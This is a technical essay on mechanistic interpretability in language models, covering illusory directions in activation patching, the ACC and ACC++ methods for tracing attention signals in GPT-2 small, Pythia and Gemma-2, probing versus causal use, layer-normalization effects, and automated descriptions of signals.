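Suppose some part of a model holds only two numbers. The first differs between prompts, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second would affect the answer if it changed, but it is zero on every prompt. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. Patching copies a value from one prompt to another, so patching along either direction alone leaves the answer unchanged.

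Patching along the diagonal between them does have an effect. Let prompt A give the vector $(1, 0)$ and prompt B give $(-1, 0)$, and let $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The amounts along $v$ are 0.71 and −0.71, so patching from A into B adds $1.41v$, which is $(1, 1)$:

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, a value that neither prompt produces, and later parts of the model respond to it.

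Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction by gradient descent so that swapping its value between prompts changes the answer as intended. They looked for the signal that determines which name the name movers avoid, first among the 3,072 neurons of the layer 8 feed-forward block. The block maps those neurons' activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity never reach the rest of the model. They then searched the residual stream just after that block.

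The table shows the fall in the logit difference as a share of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Patched direction | Whole direction | Without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, in the feed-forward block | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Trained, in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% |
| Gradient of the name movers' attention, in the residual stream | 111.5% | 106.5% |

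Most of the effect in the feed-forward block depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the answer by itself. Patching all of the block's neurons slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search in a substitute block with random weights, adding the resulting change to the real block's output. They found a direction with an even larger effect. Random weights contain nothing learned about names, so the effect must come from the block's place between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers.

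### The subspace that the name movers read

"Disconnected" is less clearly defined for the residual stream, because at least one later component reads every direction there. Makelov and colleagues therefore used the query weights of the three main name movers as a stand-in for all later components, and treated any part of a direction that these weights don't read as disconnected. Each head's query weights read 64 of the 768 dimensions, so the three together read 192.

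The trained direction had 91% of its length inside the subspace, compared with about 50% for a random direction. Patching only the part outside the subspace lowered the logit difference by 13.9%, possibly through backup name movers, which have their own query weights. The trained direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. Only the S-inhibition heads wrote different amounts along the trained direction depending on which name came first.

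This is good evidence that the direction carries the real signal. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream for a related reason. Everything written at a token passes through that stream, so no signal can bypass a patch there the way the real position signal bypasses the feed-forward block.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these cases reflect how networks represent information, since a network's vectors will generally have some component in directions that later weights ignore.

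Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network that Makelov and colleagues had used. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is $x$. The illusory direction is the diagonal between the first two numbers. The third number carries the input, so patching it should count as a genuine intervention. But Wu and colleagues show that it also fails the test of removing the disconnected part, which the output weights ignore. When they patch the third number from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is 5 with the whole direction but only 1.8 with the part that the output weights act on.

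However, this result depends on the length of the remaining part. Makelov and colleagues patch the line that it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length one. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling makes the discrepancy larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite result:

| Direction | Whole | Connected part, not rescaled | Connected part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third number (genuine) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
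| Diagonal of the first two (illusory) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

With rescaling, both directions pass. The toy network has a single output, which depends on only one direction, so the connected part of any other direction must lie along it. The test therefore can't separate genuine from illusory directions in this network. This supports Wu and colleagues' broader point that passing or failing the test doesn't define an illusion. The test can be more useful in GPT-2's feed-forward block, whose output depends on 768 directions.

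Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The patch in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a 50% reduction in logit difference. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three patches of this strength would reverse the answer.

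When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching the residual stream changed 70% of answers and patching the block changed 4%. The two groups therefore agree about where the position signal is, but disagree about whether a weak, artificial effect elsewhere deserves a special name. Either way, a changed answer doesn't show that the model normally uses the patched direction. The random-weights experiment is the clearest evidence of this.

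### Directions taken from the head's own weights

Removal can also activate a route that the model wasn't using. In the two-number example, subtracting the projection of $(1, 0)$ onto $v$ leaves $(0.5, -0.5)$, so the dormant number is no longer zero. Makelov and colleagues studied a subtraction of this form in GPT-2 XL and found that it closely approximated a method for editing facts. Without the disconnected part, the subtraction had almost no effect.

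The singular directions of a head's QK matrix avoid this problem for that head. If the head's queries ignore a vector $n$, then

$$n^\top \Omega = \sum_k \sigma_k (n^\top u_k)\, v_k^\top = 0$$

The $v_k$ are perpendicular to each other, so each $\sigma_k (n^\top u_k)$ is zero, and $n$ is perpendicular to every query-side direction with a nonzero singular value. These directions therefore have no disconnected part, whether or not they align with features as Franco and colleagues describe. ACC and ACC++ also select signals that already contribute to the head's score on the prompt, rather than training a direction to change the answer.

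ACC++ can still have a related problem when two components cancel. Suppose a head has four source tokens, and the chosen one has a scaled score of 3 while the others have 0. An early component adds 4 points to the chosen score along one direction, and a later component cancels them with −4. A third signal supplies the 3 points along another direction. Integrated gradients gives 0.83 to the early component and 0.62 to the third signal. ACC++ removes the early component's signal first, which lowers the attention weight from 87% to 11%, and then stops.

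The reported signal lies along a direction where the head's input was zero. If the later component wrote −4 only because it detected the 4, the head would have attended just as strongly without either of them. ACC would avoid this error because it first selects directions by their total contribution, which is zero here. Makelov and colleagues consider whether cancellation could instead explain their own result, with the patch separating two subspaces that normally oppose each other. They think it unlikely that strong signals often cancel almost exactly.

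The algebraic guarantee also applies only to the head whose directions we use. Suppose this head reads the diagonal $v$, while another head reads only the second number. Subtracting the projection from the shared residual stream changes the other head's input from 0 to −0.5. Unlike a local removal, a global removal can therefore affect the answer through a head that never received the signal.

### What a probe can read and what the model uses

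Researchers often choose a subspace with a probe, a simple model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether a network uses what a probe can read. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Their base models learned 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep, and correctly closed 98.2–100% of pairs at least 10 positions apart.

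One probe estimated depth, the number of brackets still open. Another estimated distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the nesting tree. The distance probe learned a projection that made the straight-line distance between two token vectors match their tree distance. On ordinary test sequences, the correlation with the true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. Both correlations were lower but still positive on longer and more deeply nested sequences.

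Sharma and colleagues then removed subspaces from the 64-dimensional residual stream. Removing the depth direction caused no loss of accuracy in four models trained on harder bracket languages. For distance, they compared the probe's subspace with random subspaces of the same rank in the base model:

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance subspace | Accuracy lost, random subspace |
|---|---|---|
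| 2 | 0.0 points | 19.7 points |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

At 16 and 32 dimensions, the standard deviation of the losses from removing the distance subspace was at least as large as their average, so only the low-rank result is clear. At 64 dimensions, both removals erase the whole vector, so the comparison is meaningless.

The random control makes the null result here more informative. Removing eight random dimensions reduces the model's accuracy by almost half, so the null result can't be explained by the model tolerating the loss of any eight dimensions.

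The control also shows that removing a random subspace is not neutral. On average, eight random dimensions out of 64 contain an eighth of the squared length of any given vector, so removing them also removes some of the information the model uses. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, eight random ones would contain about 1%. The same margin over the random control therefore doesn't mean the same thing in the two models. A signal may still matter for a particular head even if removing it does less harm than removing random directions.

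### Blocking one attention link

The second-layer head puts at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket. Sharma and colleagues blocked this link by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its attention weight zero. In the models for harder languages, this lowered long-distance accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

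Blocking a link is much cruder than removing a signal. It shows that the attention matters but not why the head attends there. It also forces the other weights to sum to one. If the blocked link had 98% of the attention, every other weight becomes 50 times as large, and the head copies a mixture that it would hardly ever copy otherwise. A random link usually has almost no weight, so blocking one as a control was almost certain to show a small effect, whatever the head did.

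Activation patching supports the same conclusion without blocking anything. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket, then restored the original vector at the position where the model predicts the closing one. This recovered none of the correct answers when done before the second layer's attention and all of them when done afterwards. They acknowledge that the complete recovery follows from the architecture, but the lack of any recovery before the second layer's attention shows that the bracket type arrives through it.

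They found much the same in a model trained to match verbs to their subjects in simple template sentences. In three of four training runs, blocking the link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth run, the model moved some of the information through its first layer, so they had to block the links in both layers.

### Why a harmless removal doesn't prove that a signal is unused

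Sharma and colleagues also removed the distance subspace from the second-layer head's queries and keys. This lowered attention to the correct bracket by 78, 82 and 89 percentage points at 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses this information, even though removing it from the residual stream did little.

The order of computation may explain the difference. The probes read the output of the final block, after the second layer's attention. If Sharma and colleagues removed the subspace at the same point, the removal came too late to affect where the head attended. But the result for queries and keys needs its own random control, because removing any eight dimensions from both might disrupt attention just as much.

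In an even clearer example from their results, a probe on the residual stream identified the bracket to be closed with 100% accuracy, yet removing the probe's direction had only a small effect. The model cannot choose the right closing bracket without this information, which has to pass through the residual stream to reach the output. The removal must have left enough of it in other directions.

A model may not use a quantity that a probe can decode, and it may depend on a quantity even if removing the probe's version of it is harmless. ACC and ACC++ avoid part of this problem by choosing directions that the head reads and removing signals before the head computes attention.

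### Layer normalization

The formula for the attention score treats a removal as simple subtraction, but a normalization step comes before the head. In GPT-2 it subtracts the average $\mu$ of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation $s$:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{s}$$

Removing a direction changes $s$, which rescales everything that remains. For example, a four-number vector with an average of zero might consist of 4 units along a direction $u$ and 3 along a perpendicular direction $w$. Its length is 5 and its standard deviation is $5/\sqrt{4} = 2.5$, so normalization gives amounts of 1.6 and 1.2. If we remove everything along $u$, the standard deviation falls to 1.5, and normalization gives 2.0 along $w$ instead of 1.2.

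Suppose a head adds the two amounts to get the scaled score for "Mary", and three other source tokens have scores of 0.

| Destination vector | Along $u$ | Along $w$ | Score | Weight of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 85% |
| $u$ removed, scale frozen at 2.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 53% |
| $u$ removed, scale recomputed | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 71% |

With the 62.5% threshold from the earlier four-token examples, removing the signal ends the attention only if we freeze the scale. Freezing the scale isolates the signal's direct contribution, while recomputing it shows what the head would do if it received the shortened vector. Freezing is also slightly artificial, because the resulting vector has a length of 1.2 and a normalized vector of four numbers always has a length of 2.

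According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removal tends to shorten the vector because a component's output is often aligned with the rest of the residual stream. When a signal points against the rest, removing it lengthens the vector, and rescaling then shrinks what remains. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the same problem for attribution scores. Ordinary gradients include the compensation from rescaling, so they underestimate a component's importance. The paper proposes treating the scale as a constant.

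The effect is much smaller for the signals that ACC++ removes. Franco and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about 0.99. At that similarity, a complete projection would shorten the vector by about 1%, and the remaining scores would grow by about 1%. A scaled score of 8 would become about 8.08, which could matter only very close to the threshold.

A frozen scale is also fairly realistic for most tokens. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) notes that the scale varies little between texts, except at the first token and at start- or end-of-text markers. The first token needs more care in source removals because many heads attend to it by default.

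Rescaling can matter more when researchers remove whole heads. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated its search for backup heads with the scale frozen. When the name movers were removed, the known backups still gained 81% as much importance as they had without freezing, so rescaling didn't create the backup effect. Freezing also made backups easier to distinguish from other heads. Researchers can also avoid rescaling by using a model without normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes the normalization steps from GPT-2 models one at a time, fine-tuning between removals. In such a model, subtracting a signal would leave the rest of the head's input unchanged.

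### Activations that the model never produces

The dormant direction and the boosted attention weights both involve activity outside the model's normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common interventions push activations away from their natural distribution. They call the divergence harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that natural inputs don't. Whether a change is harmless or pernicious can depend on the claim being tested.

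Grant and colleagues give the example of a small circuit that takes four numbers as input. Natural inputs of class A are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and those of class B are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. One of the circuit's three units adds the first two numbers, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This unit outputs zero on all four inputs. To turn B into A, they add the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. The first B input becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the unit outputs 0.5. The circuit outputs "A", as intended, but only because of a unit that no natural A input activates.

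Removing a signal can activate the same unit. The third number is 1 in every natural input, so it carries no information about the class. Setting it to zero in $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ gives the silent unit a value of 1 and raises the score for class A from 0.25 to 1.25. A researcher might conclude that the third number normally distinguishes the classes by suppressing A. Replacing the third number with its average would avoid this mistake.

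In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to find out whether such cases can be detected. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so they didn't change the models' normal behaviour. By switching the pathways off after an intervention, Liu and Chen could tell whether its success had depended on them.

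On a task with gendered pronouns, two standard measures of how far an intervention moves an activation from natural ones did worse than chance at detecting successes that came through the wrong mechanism. Their AUROC, the probability of ranking a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one, was 0.21 to 0.46. Successes through the planted pathways were often closer to natural activations, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger those pathways. The cosine similarities reported for ACC++ also measure closeness at the point of intervention, so high values don't rule out a hidden pathway later in the model.

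Liu and Chen's alternative is to record the range of each neuron later in the model during natural runs that give the same answer, then repeat the intervention with the neurons confined to those ranges. If the preference for the answer largely disappears, it depended on unnatural activity. This test had an AUROC of 0.82–1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models. Comparing the whole pattern of activity with similar natural patterns helped in some of these cases, but not reliably.

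Trained directions were especially prone to this problem. When Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task in models with detectable pathways, 81–100% of its successes went mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers cut that share from almost all to under 5%.

In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions depended on neurons outside their natural ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a subject–verb task looked suspicious after Liu and Chen barred the search from the direction it had found before and from the directions along which activations vary most. The low rate elsewhere is evidence only against pathways that the test can detect. It caught 80–94% of planted pathways that involved individual neurons outside their ranges, but at most 2.6% of those that involved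 unnatural combinations.

None of these experiments removed signals the way ACC++ does. The test also constrains only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it can miss a pathway through another attention head. One could extend the test by recording later heads' attention scores on ordinary text and checking whether a removal pushes them outside their usual ranges. Unnatural combinations of values that are each within range would still be hard to detect.

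## What has the test shown about particular heads?

Franco and colleagues ran ACC++ on 3,000 IOI prompts that use 15 sentence templates. In half of them the right answer is the first of the two names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and in the other half it is the second. For GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, they traced a separate circuit for every prompt the model answered correctly.

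Circuits were compared as sets of signals. Two signals count as the same if they have the same writing component, reading head and singular direction. The Jaccard distance between two circuits is 1 minus the share of their combined signals that appear in both. If two circuits have 150 signals each and share 50, there are 250 distinct signals and the distance is 0.8.

### Name mover 9.9 and the order of the names

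In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two groups, one for each order of the names. The groups were clearest when the comparison included singular directions, and less clear when it included only the components or the links between them. This suggests that much of the difference lies in what the heads read from each other rather than in which heads take part.

Franco and colleagues represented each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. Name mover 9.9 attends to the right name in both circuits, but it receives very different signals. The cosine similarity between its combined signals in the two circuits is negative at the final "to" and near zero at the source tokens. Head 5.9, by contrast, receives almost the same signals in both. In some cases one head replaces another. For example, the destination signals of head 3.2 in one circuit closely match those of head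 4.7 in the other.

The circuit for the second-name order comes from the prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". Four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". The S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at "to". The match raises the attention score for "Kelly" in head 9.9 and so reduces the head's attention to "Jack".

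The other circuit comes from the prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The correct name, Justin, is the first of the pair, so a signal for second items can't identify it. Heads 0.9, 0.11 and 1.9 instead supply broader structural cues, including one labeled "structural or sequence-completing token". Head 8.6 adds a signal about tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

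Both circuits also use a simpler cue, which is whether a token is a proper noun. Five feed-forward blocks and head 0.8 mark "Justin" as a proper noun, and "to" carries a matching signal that increases attention to "Justin" in name movers 9.9 and 10.0. In the sentence about Kelly, the heads that write the "second item" signal also rely partly on the first block's proper-noun signal to determine where they attend.

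The evidence for two groups is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The groups come from thousands of prompts, but the explanation comes from one sentence of each kind, and those sentences differ in wording as well as in name order. Wang and colleagues' experiments also suggested a competing description of what head 8.6 writes, in which the S-inhibition heads' position signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Adding words between those occurrences without changing the order of the names would help to distinguish the two descriptions, because a signal about second items should stay the same.

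### Wording in Pythia, and no clear rule in Gemma

Pythia-160M is similar to GPT-2 small in size and architecture, but its circuits group by the wording of the sentence and show little sign of splitting by name order. Franco and colleagues compared "While Marco and William were working at the store, Marco gave a computer to" with "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a snack to". Most heads received the same signals in both sentences, but at different words. For example, the signals of head 3.2 at "Marco" matched its signals at "Jack".

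Head 4.5 was an exception. It acts on the repeated name in both sentences, but in the second one it also acts at the final "to", where it receives a signal that marks the word as coming before a noun phrase. Franco and colleagues suggest that the model has to distinguish this "to" from the one in "commuting to". Replacing the earlier "to" with another word would test this. If they are right, head 4.5 should then stop acting at the final "to".

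In Gemma-2 2B, circuits don't separate cleanly by name order or wording. Circuits from the same template differ from each other about as much as circuits from the dataset as a whole. Even between two templates whose groups overlap, head 5.0 received nearly identical signals, while the signals to heads 1.4 and 8.1 were almost unrelated.

Some of this variation could come from ACC++ itself. When several signals are nearly equal, tiny differences between prompts can determine which of them it removes, so two prompts that use the same mechanism can have quite different circuits. Comparing the contributions of all the signals, including those ACC++ left out, would show how much of the variation is real.

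### Control signals and the default token

Researchers call the first token an attention sink when heads attend to it by default. In 2024, Franco and Crovella traced only signals that raised the attended token's score, and left what they called control signals to future work. They later used ACC to find control signals that are responsible for attention sinks on IOI prompts. These signals are in the source tokens in GPT-2 and in the destination token in Gemma-2 2B. They also report "a surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads".

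A control signal can determine whether a head does its usual job. Suppose that "Mary" has a scaled score of 3, the first token has 6 and 12 other tokens have 0. The first token gets 93% of the attention and "Mary" gets 5%. If a control signal supplies 5 of the first token's 6 points, removing it raises the share for "Mary" to 58%. The score for "Mary" is 3 both before and after the removal, but the control signal had outweighed it.

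Other research helps explain why these signals would be on the source side in GPT-2. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel found in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) that the sink comes from three things acting together: the fixed bias in each head's queries, the first feed-forward block's transformation of the position code, and the structure of the key weights. They measured how much attention tokens in the second half of a text gave to the first position in layers 4 to 11. Disrupting any part of this pathway reduced that attention significantly. Zeroing the first token's embedding did not, so the sink depends on the position, not on which token is there.

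In this account, the query side of the match is a constant in each head, so no upstream component has to write anything at the destination. Gemma-2 has no query biases, so its destination tokens would have to supply that side of the match, which would explain why its control signals are on those tokens.

The coordination between heads may simply mean that many heads read the same vector. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that such a vector at the first token collects attention for any head that needs a sink, and that it stays in place until feed-forward blocks and attention heads erase it in the last few layers. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), single heads trained to suppress their output only under certain conditions developed one dominant singular value in the QK matrix. ACC should easily find a signal that lies along one dominant direction.

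The evidence from ACC itself covers only two models on one task, and other models may create sinks differently. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that architectures missing any one of GPT-2's three ingredients still develop sinks.

### Factual questions in Gemma

Franco and colleagues also traced how Gemma-2 2B continues "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". These are some of the signals in the circuit, with the descriptions that a language model gave them:

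| Signal | Description |
|---|---|
| From the "Dallas" embedding, destination side | Names of major cities beginning with "D" |
| From the "Dallas" embedding, source side | Dallas, Texas, or things associated with it |
| The "containing" signal | Inclusion, in the form "X containing Y" |
| A signal for time and place | Links between dates and related places, entities or events |
| A signal for stock phrases | Predictable completions of formulaic sequences |

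The "Dallas" embedding has different descriptions when it helps form a query and when it helps form a key, because the head reads different directions for each. The description about dates is less convincing because the prompt doesn't contain a date.

The prompt comes from earlier work published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. The attribution graphs in that work broke down the feed-forward computation but initially took attention as given. ACC++ explains attention, but its traces stop at feed-forward blocks, and Gemma may compute "Texas" inside one of them.

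The sequence of steps is clearer for a second factual prompt, in which Gemma completes "What sport Jordan played? A: Basketball. What sport Tom Brady played? A:" with "football".

| Part of the model | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|
| Attention in layer 1 | Moves information from "Jordan" to "Basketball" |
| Attention in layer 10 | Moves information from "sport" to "Basketball" |
| Head 3.2 | Attends to "Brady" because of a signal for the main entity or subject |
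| Head 16.5 | Attends from the final colon to "Brady" because of a signal for completing words or phrases |
| Heads in layers 16, 17, 20 and 24 | Move information about football to the colon |
| Feed-forward blocks 21 and 25 | Reinforce "football" |

The circuit gives a plausible route to the answer, but the descriptions are vague at the most important step. A signal for "completion of words or phrases" could make head 16.5 attend to "Brady" in many sentences unrelated to sport.

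The diagrams of these circuits are also selective. Franco and colleagues picked out the main signals and components by hand, with help from Anthropic's model Claude, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the descriptions. The researchers could compare their account of name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small with years of earlier work, but *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that no comparable catalogue of circuits exists for Gemma-2 2B.

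### One task in four languages

Franco and colleagues translated the IOI task into Spanish, French and Portuguese, and ran 800 prompts in these languages and English through Gemma-2 2B and mGPT, a multilingual model. In both models, the circuits for all four languages used mostly the same heads and feed-forward blocks. But the circuits still grouped by language when the comparison included singular directions, so the shared components carry partly different signals across languages. In mGPT the circuits also grouped by name order, as they had in GPT-2 small.

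Calling these signals language-specific may be a slight overstatement, because Pythia's circuits grouped by wording even within English, and a translation changes nearly every word. Comparing the results with those from differently worded prompts in the same language would show how much of the separation is due to language itself.

In Gemma, the researchers also tested whether similar languages have similar circuits. For each pair of languages, they averaged the distances between circuits over 142 to 193 pairs of matching prompts, then compared the averages with a database of linguistic differences. Circuit distance correlated strongly with differences in syntax and language family. It had no significant correlation with the other four measures, which included sound systems and geography.

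Four languages give only six pairs, however, and each language appears in three of them. Shuffling the four languages shows how often chance would give an equally strong correlation, but there are only 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.04. Shuffling the six pairs gives 720 arrangements, but wrongly treats the pairs as independent. English is also the only Germanic language, while the other three are Romance, so anything that sets English apart could produce both correlations.

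A bilingual prompt gives more specific evidence about individual heads. It is an English sentence in which Mary gives someone a book and a card, followed by its French translation up to "un livre et une". Gemma assigns the missing word, "carte", a probability of 99%. Heads 18.6 and 19.1 attend from "une" to "card" and supply about 19% of the traced support for "carte". They don't appear in the trace for the runner-up, "lettre". Without the English sentence, the probability of "carte" falls to about 8%. This drop fits the proposed role of the two heads, but deleting the sentence also removes everything else in it. Removing only the signals that lead these heads to "card" would be a better test.

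### How a language model describes the signals

Franco and colleagues automated the work of finding out what each signal means. They first find what a destination signal best matches in the source token. For a destination signal with direction $p$, this is

$$q = \frac{\Omega^\top p}{\|\Omega^\top p\|}$$

They then search 10,000 texts from The Pile, in chunks of 32 tokens, for the token pairs with the highest values of

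$$\left(x^{d\top} p\right)\left(q^\top x^s\right)$$

A 70-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 reads the top 40 examples and writes a short description. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, then receives the description with 20 of those top examples and 20 random ones, and labels each example by whether the description fits the marked tokens. A signal counts as interpretable if the description is judged to fit significantly more of the top examples than of the random ones. The significance test includes a correction meant to keep false positives to 5% of the signals that pass.

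The signals came from 100 IOI prompts per model.

| Model | Signals | Judge's median accuracy | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 70% | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 65% | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 60% | 31% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate. Franco and colleagues compare these results with a median of 76% for sparse autoencoder features in an earlier study.

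A signal can pass with a fairly poor description. Suppose the judge accepts 17 of the 20 top examples and 9 of the 20 random ones, so the description seems to fit almost half of the random examples. The judge's accuracy is then 70%, the median for GPT-2 small, and the p-value is about 0.009. That is low enough to pass in any layer where at least a fifth of the signals have p-values that low or lower.

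The top examples in the test are also among the 40 from which the first model wrote the description, so a description that fits only those examples could pass. Testing it on new high-scoring examples would fix this. The first model was supposed to decline to give a description unless it was more than 90% certain. It declined for less than 1% of the signals in every model, so the fact that it gave a description is no evidence that the description is right.

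Franco and colleagues acknowledge that the search for examples favours direct reasons to attend to a token and may miss signals that work by suppressing competing tokens. The search also can't distinguish a signal from its opposite, because reversing $p$ also reverses $q$, so the product stays the same and the search returns the same examples. This matters for name mover 9.9, because its signals at "to" point in partly opposite directions for the two name orders. Different descriptions of these signals might reflect two different signals or opposite amounts of one signal. Comparing the singular directions and signs would show which.

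A description that fits text from The Pile may not capture what the signal does in the traced sentence. The top examples for the signal from head 8.6 to head 9.9 are mostly computer code and mathematics, such as "arr1" followed by "arr2", along with a passage about the proteins IRS-1 and IRS-2. The description "second item in a parallel pair" fits these examples well. It is reasonable to extend it to "Kelly", but the judge never tests whether it applies there.

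*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) also uses automatic descriptions, but it describes the singular directions of the weights without first tracing a prompt. This difference matters less for most ACC++ signals, because each has only one singular direction and so gets the same examples whichever component wrote it. So when four heads write signals described as "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly", the shared description may show only that they write along the same direction.

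These models are also very small by 2026 standards. GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters, according to *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025), and Gemma-2 2B has between 2 and 3 billion, while the largest open models have a trillion or more. The share of interpretable signals was lowest in Gemma, the largest of the three, but size is not the only factor, because the share differs by 13 percentage points between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, which are nearly the same size. Three models are too few to predict the share in a model hundreds of times larger.
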